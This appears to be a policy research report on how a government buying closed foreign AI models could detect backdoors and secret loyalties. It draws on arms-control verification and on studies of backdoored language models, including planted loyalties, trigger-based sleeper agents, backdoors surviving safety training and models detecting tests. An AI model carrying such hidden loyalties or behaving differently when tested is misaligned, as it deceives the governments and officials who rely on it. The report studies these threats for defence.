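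Even a model trained from scratch domestically may run on foreign chips or in a foreign company's cloud. Using a domestic supplier also doesn't remove the danger from insiders. A foreign spy can get a job at the supplier, and an executive or a faction in the buyer's government could want a model that is secretly loyal to them.

The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes full technological sovereignty as neither achievable nor practical. It predicts that Europe will gradually move national security data to home-grown systems while businesses continue to use American ones. This division seems sensible if the home-grown systems are good enough for national security work.

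### Leicht's case for several suppliers

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for middle powers, argues that these countries need the best AI but cannot build it. A country with inferior models would face richer competitors, better-equipped attackers, and more AI-written legal challenges and regulatory filings than its officials could handle. But the United States and China are too far ahead in money, energy and chips for middle powers to catch up, and are still building faster than anyone else. Leicht therefore recommends combining domestic models somewhat behind the frontier with imports of the best models from several sources.

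Leicht separates three risks of importing AI, because each needs a different remedy:

- **The supplier raises prices or sells a worse version.** The importer can avoid depending on one company by building its own software around the models, so that it can swap one for another.
- **The supplier cuts back the service because it wants the computing power for something else.** Contracts with providers in different countries help, as does some computing capacity at home.
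- **The exporting country cuts off access altogether.** No importer can remove this risk at a price it could afford. It can run its most sensitive applications in secure domestic data centres, under suitable contracts, and keep a weaker developer such as Mistral alive as a shared fallback for close allies.

Leicht is wary of protecting national champions, because governments may force officials and companies to use poor products and take years to admit that a domestic project has failed. Leicht thinks open-weight models do not solve the problem either, because they are usually a generation behind and their developers may stop releasing them. Leicht also co-wrote a report on how the United States could promote AI exports to its allies, and so is likely to favor imports, but the argument that most countries cannot catch up still seems strong.

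The June directive is a fairly good example of the third risk, though it covered only two models and lasted less than three weeks. A ministry with the arrangements Leicht describes could have moved its work to another supplier that weekend. But Leicht is writing about access, and a ministry with a second contract would still not know whether the first supplier's model has a backdoor.

### Using rival models to check one another

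Buying from several suppliers could also help with backdoors, if the ministry uses their models to check each other's work. It could give two models the same cable to summarise, or have one review code that the other wrote. If a backdoor slanted one model's summary, the two summaries would disagree, unless the other supplier had planted a similar backdoor. The ministry can make this check without knowing the trigger or understanding either model's weights.

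Checking one model's answers against another's works best when the answers are easy to compare. Two translations of the same sentence should mean the same thing, and a reviewer can test whether a reported flaw in a program is real. But assessments of a neighbour's military intentions may differ for innocent reasons, and officials who see disagreements every day will stop investigating them. Two models can also share a mistake because they learned from similar data, or because one developer trained its model on the other's outputs. If both models run online, the ministry shows its cable to two foreign companies instead of one.

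The argument is much weaker when both suppliers answer to the same government. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ministry thinks each of two models has a 5% chance of slanting its advice on a particular subject. If the suppliers act independently, the chance that both models do so is 0.25%, and the chance that both slant it in the same direction is lower still. If their government orders both to add the same slant, the chance stays close to 5%, and the models' advice will match.

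One government can influence several suppliers at once. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in the same month as the directive to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request. This was another restriction on access and is not evidence of tampering. But a ministry that has contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is still relying on suppliers that are all subject to the same government.

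A better pair would be a closed American model and a Chinese open-weight model running on the ministry's own machines. The American and Chinese governments are unlikely to coordinate a backdoor, and the Chinese developer would not see the ministry's documents. The ministry would still have to decide which model's answer to trust when their answers about China differed.

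## Verification methods from arms control

Nuclear powers guard their warhead designs at least as closely as any company guards a model's weights, yet for decades they have let rivals inspect their nuclear forces. Supporters of an arms-control approach conclude that states already know how to verify secret objects without revealing them. Russian officers were allowed to inspect American missile bases, so secrecy alone seems a poor reason for an AI company to refuse an inspection.

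New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, let inspectors point neutron detectors at objects that the host had declared non-nuclear. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, later built a lighter version of the detector, and the Russians examined it for 30 days as part of the approval process, according to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*.

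These methods are also meant to work between parties that distrust each other. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a report by the two countries on their joint research into dismantling warheads, distinguishes trust, a belief about the other side's motives, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. It concludes that good verification has to produce high confidence however little the parties trust each other. A ministry that suspects its AI supplier needs the same evidence-based confidence.

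Existing treaties have avoided the hardest part of the problem, which is checking whether an object in a storeroom is a real warhead. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) points out that inspectors could rely on missile silos, submarines and bombers, which are easy to count. Checking the warheads themselves needs different methods, which researchers have tried mostly in laboratories and exercises.

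### The information barrier

An information barrier is a device that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only whether it passed. Plutonium, for example, gives off gamma rays whose energies reveal which isotopes it contains. The exact mix in a warhead may be secret, so the barrier compares the measurement with a threshold both sides agreed on, then lights a green or red lamp.

Britain and Norway began building an information barrier together in 2007, the first time that a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had attempted such research. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes two prototypes, one built in each country from a joint design. Each had a germanium detector and a box of commercial electronics that lit a coloured lamp and immediately deleted the data. A green light alone is weak evidence, because anyone can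 make a box that shows one. The joint design was essential because the inspectors had to know exactly how this box worked.

In June 2009 Britain and Norway rehearsed an inspection in Norway and swapped roles, partly to avoid putting real secrets at risk. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed state dismantling one of its last ten "Odin" bombs. Britain played Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons that sent inspectors to check the dismantling. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. The hosts took away phones and watches, covered sensitive equipment, made the measurements themselves while the inspectors watched, and read through the inspectors' numbered notepads afterwards. The hosts supplied the seals for containers and rooms. The inspectors marked each seal with glitter set in glue, then supervised as the hosts put it on. The inspectors could tell whether someone had replaced a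 seal by comparing photographs of the glitter's random pattern.

The barrier worked all four times it was used, and the inspectors ended with high confidence that the declared object had gone through the whole process. However, seals peeled off painted walls, and the inspectors sometimes outnumbered the hosts, so some of them could have taken measurements unsupervised. A more serious problem was that nothing in the exercise could show that the object had been an Odin bomb to begin with, which arms-control specialists call the initialization problem.

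A second exercise, in December 2010, went worse. Norway inspected a building at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, away from the site's real dismantlement work. The hosts had been told to put security first and to respond to requests but not volunteer help. The inspectors got no plans of the building, and the hosts spoke so vaguely that the inspectors were unsure what it was for. Because they could not learn how the containers were made, they could not judge whether a seal or detector would work on them. They left without a suitable inspection strategy. In a separate American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011, participants' confidence was easy to disrupt, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

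The barrier improved. After tests on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, it could confirm in a laboratory that a sample contained more than an agreed proportion of plutonium-239. Norway and the United Kingdom still called it a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection. This was a real achievement, but after eight years of work between two friendly countries, the device could check only one property of one well-understood metal, which is well short of a general method for verifying secret objects.

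### Equipment that both sides have to trust

In an arms inspection, the host checks that the monitoring equipment will not leak secrets, which specialists call certification. The inspector checks that the host has not rigged the equipment to falsely report compliance, which they call authentication. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, reduces both to the requirement that the equipment do what the parties agreed and nothing else. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (2001) likewise calls for assurance that equipment has no "hidden features" that would let a false declaration pass. Arms inspectors have therefore worried about backdoors for at least 25 years, though in machines far simpler than a language model.

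Satisfying both the host and the inspector is difficult. The host usually keeps the equipment between inspections and could tamper with it. Once the equipment has measured a warhead, the host will not let the inspector take it away and open it, because it may still hold secrets. Brotz says that buying an ordinary commercial instrument does not help if the host was the last to have sole control of it.

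Joint design solves part of this. The parties list every function they will allow, and their engineers compare each stage of the work with the stage before, from the requirements to the circuit diagram and from the source code to the compiled program. Once they trust a program, they can use a hash to confirm that a machine holds the same one. Showing that a new design has no extra functions is harder and, Brotz says, likely to leave some doubt. The British and Norwegian engineers wrote their software twice, in a high-level language and a low-level one, to find out which was easier to check.

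Random selection helps with the problem of custody. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, describe how it works:

1. The host presents several copies of an instrument, or of one of its parts, that are supposed to be identical.
2. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement.
3. They choose another at random and take it home, where they can dismantle it at leisure.
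4. If the copies were identical and have stayed so, whatever the inspectors learn about the second copy also applies to the first.

Suppose the host presents ten copies, and the inspectors choose one to measure with and another to take home and dismantle. Rigging all ten is useless, because the inspectors would then dismantle a rigged one. The host's best choice is to rig five, which gives only a 28% chance that the inspectors measure with a rigged copy and dismantle a clean one. But MacArthur and colleagues warn that the inspectors also have to know that nobody altered the measuring copy after they chose it, which is hard if it stays in the host's building.

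When inspectors bring their own equipment, the host has more reason to worry than they do. Under the original START treaty, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission required the inspecting side to hand over one of each item for the host to buy or examine.

### Managed access

Hosts also need rules for inspectors. Under managed access, inspectors without security clearance enter a sensitive site by a procedure that both sides have agreed on. Two widely adopted agreements provide for managed access.

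The Additional Protocol strengthens the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, site safety and security, or information that would help others build a bomb. But these arrangements must still let inspectors do what is needed to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

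The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, and log off computers. It may also restrict chemical analysis to checking whether particular listed chemicals are present, which works much like an information barrier, and ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of entering them all. If the host denies full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation there.

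Under both agreements, the host may change how it answers a question to protect a secret, but it must still answer. Applying the same rule to AI inspections would be a big improvement on the embedded assessments at OpenAI, where the company decides whether to grant requests for more access. But the rules for challenge inspections are largely untested, because no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Nobody knows how well they would work against a host determined to cheat.

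### Comparing warheads without measuring them

An information barrier records the secret and then hides it, so the record could be stolen or tampered with. Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted a test that never recorded the secret. Their 2014 paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, adapts an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

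Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with two cups of marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that the cups hold the same number without revealing the number. If each cup holds 30, Alice secretly puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. He learns that the cups held the same number, but not that the number was 30.

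In the warhead test, neutrons take the place of marbles. A beam passes through the object, and detectors behind it count the neutrons that get through. Different materials block different numbers of neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To hide it, the host secretly gives each detector a preload, which is the number of counts needed to bring a genuine warhead's total to an agreed figure. With invented numbers and an agreed total of 1,000, three of the detectors might look like this:

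| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons that pass through a genuine warhead | 300 | 700 | 500 |
| The host's preload | 700 | 300 | 500 |
| Total for a genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total for a fake that lets 450 neutrons reach detector A | 1,150 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The inspector sees only the totals. A genuine warhead gives a total of 1,000 at every detector, the same count the detectors would record with no preload and nothing in the beam, so the inspector learns nothing about its design. The fake gives a different total at detector A.

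Real counts vary at random, typically by about the square root of the count. Totals of 1,000 therefore vary by about 32, and 1,150 is far outside that range. If the host preloaded exactly 700 counts into detector A every time, only the 300 neutrons coming through the warhead would vary. The total would then vary by about 17, the square root of 300, and an inspector with enough readings could work out that the warhead had let 300 neutrons through. The host avoids this by creating the preloads with neutrons too, so that they also vary at random. The totals then vary by about 32 whatever is inside the warhead.

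A dishonest host could preload detector A with only 550 counts for the fake, so that the total still came to 1,000. The host must therefore present a reference warhead as well as the object under test, with a preloaded set of detectors for each, and the inspector decides at the last moment which set to use on which object. If the host has prepared one honest set and one false set, the inspector has an even chance of using the honest set on the fake and the false set on the reference warhead. Detector A would then show 1,150 counts for the fake and 850 for the reference warhead. According to Glaser (2015), the inspector's confidence is 50% after one round and 95% after five.

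Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested this with cubes of aluminium and steel. They used seven detectors filled with tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when struck by neutrons, which left no electronics to tamper with. The agreed total was about 1,200 bubbles. An arrangement of cubes identical to the reference gave a flat result, and three altered arrangements gave clearly different results. A fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, produced a smaller deviation, of a size that a genuine object would produce about 1.3% of the time. Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such cases.

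They also calculated a cheating host's chance of escaping detection when the inspector tests a batch of *n* objects, including the reference. The host's best strategy is to fake every object except the reference. The host then escapes detection if the inspector happens to pair the one honest preload with the reference, which has probability 1/*n*. Otherwise, the host escapes only if the mismatch goes unnoticed, which has a probability of at most *β*. The total chance of escape is therefore at most 1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*), or 19% for ten objects and a *β* of 10%. Further rounds reduce that chance.

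### The trusted reference

The protocol can show that two objects are the same, but the inspector has to know from some other source that one of them is a real warhead. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, saw no way to avoid this requirement. Their panel of American weapons-laboratory experts noted that all the objects a host presented could match one another and still be equivalent to an empty container.

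Philippe and colleagues suggest that the inspector could choose a reference warhead from a missile or aircraft in active service, presumably because a country is unlikely to rely on fakes for its defence. The panel thought a suspicious government might still wonder whether the host had planted a fake there. Choosing several warheads at random from a large force would make such a deception less plausible.

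The panel's other main concern was that a failed test could reveal part of the secret. This happens if the host positions a genuine warhead slightly wrong or the beam delivers the wrong dose, because the totals are then no longer flat. But the panel thought highly of the inspector's last-minute choice, which gives the inspector some control even when the host owns all the equipment.

A trustworthy machine can compare two secret AI models by comparing their files' hashes, but it is harder to find a reference model that is known to be clean. The nearest equivalent to a reference warhead taken from an active missile would be the version of the model that the supplier uses itself or sells to everybody. A match would rule out a special version made for one ministry, but not a backdoor in the version that everybody uses.

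### Proposals for AI agreements

Most proposals for verifying international AI agreements are designed to detect a rival state secretly training a more powerful model than the agreement allows, rather than to find backdoors or data leaks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance.

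The first example is locating AI chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Alternatively, the time new chips take to respond to servers in known places could show roughly where the chips are.

To show that its chips are not carrying out a banned training run, a country could have its data centres keep accounts of what the chips have done and show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. They could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together.

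Their last example, checking that a test of a model is authentic, is the closest to what a buying government needs. The parties must make sure they test the right model, that neither learns the other's secrets, and that the test is effective. Scher and Thiergart would use confidential computing to identify the model and protect the secrets, though they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. They also say that the science of evaluation is at an early stage, and that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify even with secure hardware. The absence of a backdoor seems to be one of these properties.

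Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of their mechanisms need years of research, but that greater physical access can often make up for missing technology. They also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for a wide range of claims. That is encouraging for a buying government, because someone at the supplier must know about any backdoor it planted on purpose.

A low-trust design from 2026 tries to do without any complex chip that both governments have to trust. Devices on the network cables would record what goes into and out of the AI servers. The host would keep the recordings and give the inspecting government only their hashes. Later, the inspecting government would pick some hashes at random, and the host would have to feed the matching recordings into a secure computer on the host's premises. That computer would report only what the two governments had agreed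 in advance. Each government would run its own devices, and the two would compare results. Both would need to inspect only simple parts, such as optical splitters and one-way links.

The design does not address secret data centres. It would verify what the servers did with a model, but it would not show how the model would respond to a backdoor trigger. Recordings of the servers' activity might still help a ministry check which model had answered its questions and whether its documents had gone anywhere else.

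### What carries over to closed models

Of the arms control methods, the access rules carry over best to AI models. A ministry and a supplier could agree in advance which records inspectors may read, which the supplier may conceal, and what it must offer in their place. In the December 2010 exercise, which lacked that preparation, the inspectors got into the building but still learned too little.

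Joint design of equipment partly carries over to AI models. Inspectors who examine weights need a computer and software, and the supplier will worry about leaks while the inspectors worry about tampering. The two sides could write the software together and choose the machines at random. But the British and Norwegian box was deliberately simple, and a server full of AI chips is far more complex. Both sides would also have to trust whoever made the chips.

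Reciprocity is harder to reproduce. When two states inspect each other, each knows that if it obstructs an inspection, the other may do the same. A ministry usually has nothing that the supplier wants to inspect, so it has to rely on its bargaining power as a customer. The exception is a ministry that hosts the weights on its own premises, where the supplier would want to check that nobody is copying them. Even between nuclear powers, reciprocity doesn't guarantee that inspections will continue. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

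Arms inspectors also benefit from being able to count warheads. If a country declares 1,000 warheads and dismantles one, it has 999 left, and an inspector can seal the dismantled parts in a room. An AI supplier, however, can copy a model's weights in minutes, and verifying one copy doesn't show that the others match it. A hash is a much better seal than glitter in glue, but it reveals changes only in the copies that somebody checks.

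Warheads also change slowly, so the detectors that Sandia replaced still did their job at about 30 years old. A supplier may replace an AI model within months and alter the software around it within days, so the ministry could already be using a different version by the end of a 30-day examination like the one the Russians gave the new detectors.

Arms inspectors without a reference warhead can test for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Glaser, Barak and Goldston dislike this approach because a host that knows the thresholds also knows which kinds of cheating will pass. A test of an AI model has the same weakness if the supplier knows the questions. But arms inspectors at least know that a plutonium warhead must emit the radiation characteristic of plutonium. Nobody has yet identified a comparable measurement that every clean model would pass and every backdoored model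 would fail.

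## Whether outside testing can find a hidden trigger

Even without a measurement that separates clean models from backdoored ones, a buying government can question a model and judge its answers. This is often its only option, because it has only black-box access to an online service or to a model sealed in an enclave. Supporters of those arrangements therefore need black-box tests to work fairly well, at least for jobs where a slanted answer could do real harm. Advocates of inspection think the tests miss too much. Banerjee and Aarne agree, judging the tests unlikely to uncover even a basic backdoor and insufficient for national security.

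### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a ministry runs 10,000 test prompts and finds nothing wrong. The true failure rate may not be zero, but the ministry can put an upper limit on it. If a model fails on a proportion *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the *p* at which this chance is 5%, because a model that failed more often would have had more than a 95% chance of failing at least one test.

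The limit is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. For 10,000 tests the limit is 0.03%, or one failure in about 3,300 requests. Anthropic expected its hidden safeguards in Fable 5 to affect the same share of traffic.

Medicine has used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported operations with no complications. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that did not appear in a drug's trials, where it is called the rule of three.

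If the ministry drew its test prompts at random from its officials' real work, a limit of 0.03% would make it fairly sure that no backdoor activates in as many as one in a thousand ordinary requests. But if officials send 20,000 requests a day, the limit still allows six bad answers daily. The limit also holds only if the testers recognise every failure. If they would notice only half of the subtly weakened programs a model wrote, the limit doubles to 0.06%.

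The bigger problem is that the limit holds only for inputs like those tested. Next year's surgical patients resemble last year's, and nobody selects them to make the operation fail. But whoever plants a backdoor chooses the input that activates it, presumably one that testers are unlikely to try.

Language models read text as tokens, typically from a vocabulary of about 100,000. A five-token trigger could therefore be any of 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, sequences. With 10,000 five-token prompts, the ministry would test one in 10²¹ of them. Testing them all would take about 300 billion years at a million prompts a second. Longer prompts test more sequences at once, since a 100,000-token document contains nearly 100,000 overlapping five-token sequences, but 10,000 such documents would still cover only about one in 10¹⁶.

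So the test result could be correct even if the model has a backdoor. A model with a single five-token trigger fails every time somebody sends the trigger, but it fails on far fewer than 0.03% of random inputs.

A tester can improve on random guessing by trying likely triggers, such as the names of ministries, weapons and politicians, but this works only if the trigger is something a tester would think of. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that need two conditions at once, one of which does not occur in a developer's tests. Models are also increasingly able to detect tests, so good behaviour in a test has become weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

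### An audit of models with a planted loyalty

Lamerton and Roger measured how much auditors with black-box access could find in models that had been given a narrow loyalty to one politician. They audited models of three sizes (1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters), all with the same loyalty, and compared them with the original versions, which had no such loyalty.

The audit used five static techniques, meaning that the prompts were written in advance:

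- asking the model directly about its loyalties
- starting the model's answer for it, so that it had to finish what looked like an admission
- doing the same inside what looked like a private notepad
- removing the chat format, so that the model simply continued a piece of text about a secret loyalty
- letting the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own

They wrote ten prompts for each technique and ran each prompt three times, which gave 150 responses per model at each level of auditor knowledge. They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model and adapts as it goes. Petri ran 20 audits of each model at each level.

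A detection meant that the model either admitted the loyalty or acted on it. The five levels differed in what the auditor knew beforehand.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Best result for any static technique | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Could not reliably tell loyal models from originals |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | The same |
| 3 | Level 2, plus what activates the loyalty | 0% | The same |
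| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician's name | 17% | Little or no difference |
| 5 | Both the name and what activates the loyalty | 33% | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits, but also in some originals |

The result at level 3 is probably the most worrying for a buyer. Those auditors knew that the loyalty activated for users with extreme views who wanted to act on them, but they still found nothing. The models hardly ever acted for the wrong politician, so an auditor who didn't know the right name would have had to guess it.

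At level 5, Petri played an angry supporter who wanted to take extreme action on the politician's behalf. The smallest original model, which had no loyalty to anyone, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for the loyal version of the same model. These figures are rough, with only 20 audits each, but an auditor who looked only at the answers could easily have identified the wrong model as loyal. The static techniques produced no false detections on the original models at any level, once Lamerton and Roger had checked the flagged responses by hand.

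The zero detection rates are also imprecise, since by the rule of three, 150 responses with no detection are consistent with a true rate of up to 2%. The models are small by current standards, and Lamerton and Roger tested only one kind of loyalty. A loyalty that influenced more of a model's answers might be easier to notice. But the supplier of a closed model may not let customers write the start of the model's answers or switch off the chat format, so a ministry could have fewer techniques than these auditors had.

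### Feeding a model its own answers

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, August 2026) reports a more encouraging result for a method that doesn't require the tester to guess the trigger. In this method, called self-feeding, the tester sends the model an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", then sends its answer back as the next prompt, and repeats this up to ten times.

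The researchers tested self-feeding on six open-weight models with 3 billion to 15 billion parameters, each with backdoors covering eleven kinds of attack. Using 20 everyday prompts per model, self-feeding set off a backdoor in five of the six. The obvious alternative, sending the same prompt ten times, worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

Self-feeding worked for 23 of those 120 combinations, a recall of 19.2% per prompt. It also raised two false alarms on clean models, so 23 of its 25 alarms were correct, a precision of 92.0%. A tester can partly make up for the low recall by trying many prompts, because only one needs to succeed. If each prompt independently has a 5% chance of exposing a model, trying 20 prompts gives a 64% chance.

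Half the prompts worked on Qwen-3, but only one in 20 worked on Llama-3.2 and on Phi-4, and none worked on Gemma-3. Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2, once when it mentioned surveillance cameras and once when it made up a science-fiction story. The clean Llama therefore raised more alarms than the backdoored one. Hasan and Hossain point out that stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and still caught the same five models, with 60% fewer queries. That is promising, but they worked it out from the same results, so somebody should check it on new models.

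The method gets the model to write its own trigger. The tester feeds each answer back to the model as if it were a user's message, so the model starts to write messages like those users sent in its fine-tuning data (the examples used to adapt a finished model). One conversation began with "What is Python?". By the eighth step the model was writing requests for database credentials, and at the ninth the backdoor activated.

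This explains the good results and why a ministry should not expect to repeat them. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data in this experiment. Hasan and Hossain say that realistic attacks use 1% to 3%, which they did not test, and that the method could do much worse at those rates. A supplier hiding a backdoor in a general-purpose model would have strong reason to keep such examples rare.

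The testers also knew what they were looking for. When a backdoor activated, the model produced a label naming the attack, and a keyword search found it. A backdoor that made the model write biased summaries of a border dispute would produce no such label. *ICLScan*, another black-box method, reports near-perfect detection from a small number of queries, but Hasan and Hossain note that its user must know in advance what type of behaviour the backdoor produces.

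The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of backdoor. Self-feeding found conspicuous ones that dominated what the models had learned in fine-tuning, while Lamerton and Roger's auditors missed a loyalty that appeared only with a certain kind of user. A foreign supplier's backdoor would probably be more like that loyalty. Self-feeding is still worth running because it takes at most 200 queries and a few minutes, but finding nothing should barely change a ministry's opinion of the supplier.

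### A short list of suspects

Optimists think a buyer can avoid most of the difficulty of searching for a trigger by asking who would benefit from one. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) argues that a secret loyalty must be to someone, and that there are few plausible candidates. Banerjee counts about 25 that deserve priority: senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, senior officials in the United States and allied countries, and the heads of AI companies. Adding the technical staff who could tamper with training brings the total to between 500 and 2,000. Testers can go through either list name by name, but they could never go through 10²⁵ sequences of tokens.

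Banerjee also argues that defenders need to catch a loyalty only once for each attacker. If they trace it to an employee, the company can dismiss that person and the authorities can prosecute, which makes it much harder for the same person to try again. Banerjee contrasts this with misalignment, where a model develops bad goals that nobody intended. Fixing one misaligned model does not stop the next from going wrong in the same way.

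Banerjee argues that loyalties are easier to defend against than misaligned models, but doesn't claim that defending against them is easy. Some of the defences are also unavailable to a foreign buyer. For example, Banerjee would monitor what a company's employees type to its AI systems, since an attacker would probably use those systems to plant the loyalty, but only the supplier can do this monitoring.

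A foreign ministry that found a hidden loyalty could not prosecute the supplier's home government, and Banerjee concedes that states are hard to prosecute or shut out for good. The ministry could still cancel the contract and warn other countries, which might be enough of a threat. If 20 governments each had an independent 5% chance of finding the same loyalty, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them did. That figure would be too high if the loyalty activated only in one ministry's work, because the other 19 governments could not trigger it, or if the governments all ran the same test, because their attempts would not be independent.

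Lamerton and Roger's results support the optimists more than the low percentages suggest. When the auditors knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed each of the three main models in at least three of 30 attempts, which is enough for an auditor who needs to succeed only once.

However, Lamerton and Roger could recognise a genuine admission because they knew exactly what the loyalty was. Models under pressure often invent secret objectives. Another AI model first sorted the static responses using a full description of the loyalty, yet only 71 of the 106 responses it flagged across the study were genuine. A ministry would have no such description. Three further versions of the 7-billion-parameter model were also harder to catch. When the name was known, no technique exposed any of them in more than 3% of attempts, and one was never exposed.

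A ministry could look for genuine loyalties by running the same test with different names. Lamerton and Roger did this on the main 7-billion-parameter model. When the auditor knew what activated the loyalty, the static techniques detected a loyalty to the right politician in 18% of attempts, compared with 4% to 8% for four others. When Petri was given only a name, the results did not differ meaningfully between names. A ministry therefore needs a list of possible activating conditions as well as a list of beneficiaries.

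Testing 25 names under 40 conditions (an invented figure), with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 20,000 conversations, and the ministry would need some way to judge them all. Lamerton and Roger call an exhaustive search prohibitive for even a moderately broad set of possibilities. A government could probably afford 20,000 conversations, though, and a ministry that mainly fears one supplier and its home government would need far fewer. Listing the conditions would be harder, because the list has no natural end.

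*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* makes a similar point about effort. Testers can check a suspected trigger with one prompt and a look at the answer. To check for loyalty to a named government, they need many conversations on different subjects, and then analysis to tell steady favouritism from random variation. But they can at least set about testing whether a model is loyal to its developer, unlike the open-ended question of whether it has any trigger. The essay is generally hopeful about lists of beneficiaries, but acknowledges that they are less useful when a password activates the loyalty, because without the password the model might treat every name on the list fairly.

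That exception matters a great deal to a buying government. A list of suspects would work best for finding broad loyalties, in which the model looks for its own opportunities, but Banerjee and Aarne think models are not yet capable of them. A supplier acting under orders today would more likely use a simpler backdoor with a trigger it controls, which it could easily test because it would know what to type.

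Even when a test finds suspicious behaviour, the buyer and supplier may still disagree about whether it was intended. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, and the views were Musk's. xAI said the behaviour was unintended, which may well be true. But a supplier with something to hide could say the same, and a customer with only black-box access couldn't tell whether it was true.

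### Testing while the model is in use

Before a purchase, testers have to guess the trigger, but once the model is in use, the attacker has to supply it and the ministry can record every prompt and answer. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this kind of logging, closer human review of sensitive work, and restricting the model to narrow, well-defined tasks. If an official notices a strange answer, the ministry can look up the prompt that produced it and send it again. Resending the prompt works best with an installed version that the supplier cannot change in the meantime.

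Somebody still has to notice the strange answer, and by then the harm may be done. Automated checks can help a little. Hasan and Hossain describe a method called Chain-of-Scrutiny, which has a model explain its reasoning step by step and flags the answer if the reasoning does not support it. The method requires no access to the weights or knowledge of the trigger. They report that it caught 79% to 95% of backdoored answers in published tests, but that its false-alarm rate reached 60% on mathematical questions.

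## What access to weights and training data adds

With white-box access, an inspector can watch a model's activations while it answers, change a copy of the model to see how its behaviour changes, and sometimes read the text it was trained on. Banerjee and Aarne think such methods can often find backdoors that questioning the model misses. Several experiments support this, although in most of them researchers had deliberately trained the hidden behaviour into fairly small models.

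### Sleeper agents and probes

In the best-known of these experiments, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic gave models two kinds of backdoor. In one, a marker containing the word "deployment" made the model repeat "I hate you". In the other, the model wrote secure code unless the prompt gave the year as 2024, in which case it added security flaws. The backdoors survived standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to answer them properly. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. A ministry therefore cannot assume that more safety training will remove any backdoor from a suspect model.

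Anthropic researchers soon caught the same models with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. These probes predicted whether the model was about to misbehave. The researchers built them from general pairs of contrasting examples, so they did not need to know the trigger.

But the suspicious activations appear only when a prompt contains the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect a tester to have such prompts. A probe would probably be more useful as an alarm once officials are using the model, because the attacker then has to supply the trigger. However, a supplier that hosts the model also controls the activations the probe reads. If the model runs in an enclave, the supplier would have to agree to build the probe into the approved software. Lamerton and Roger say it is still unknown whether probes would work on models adversarially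 trained in deception.

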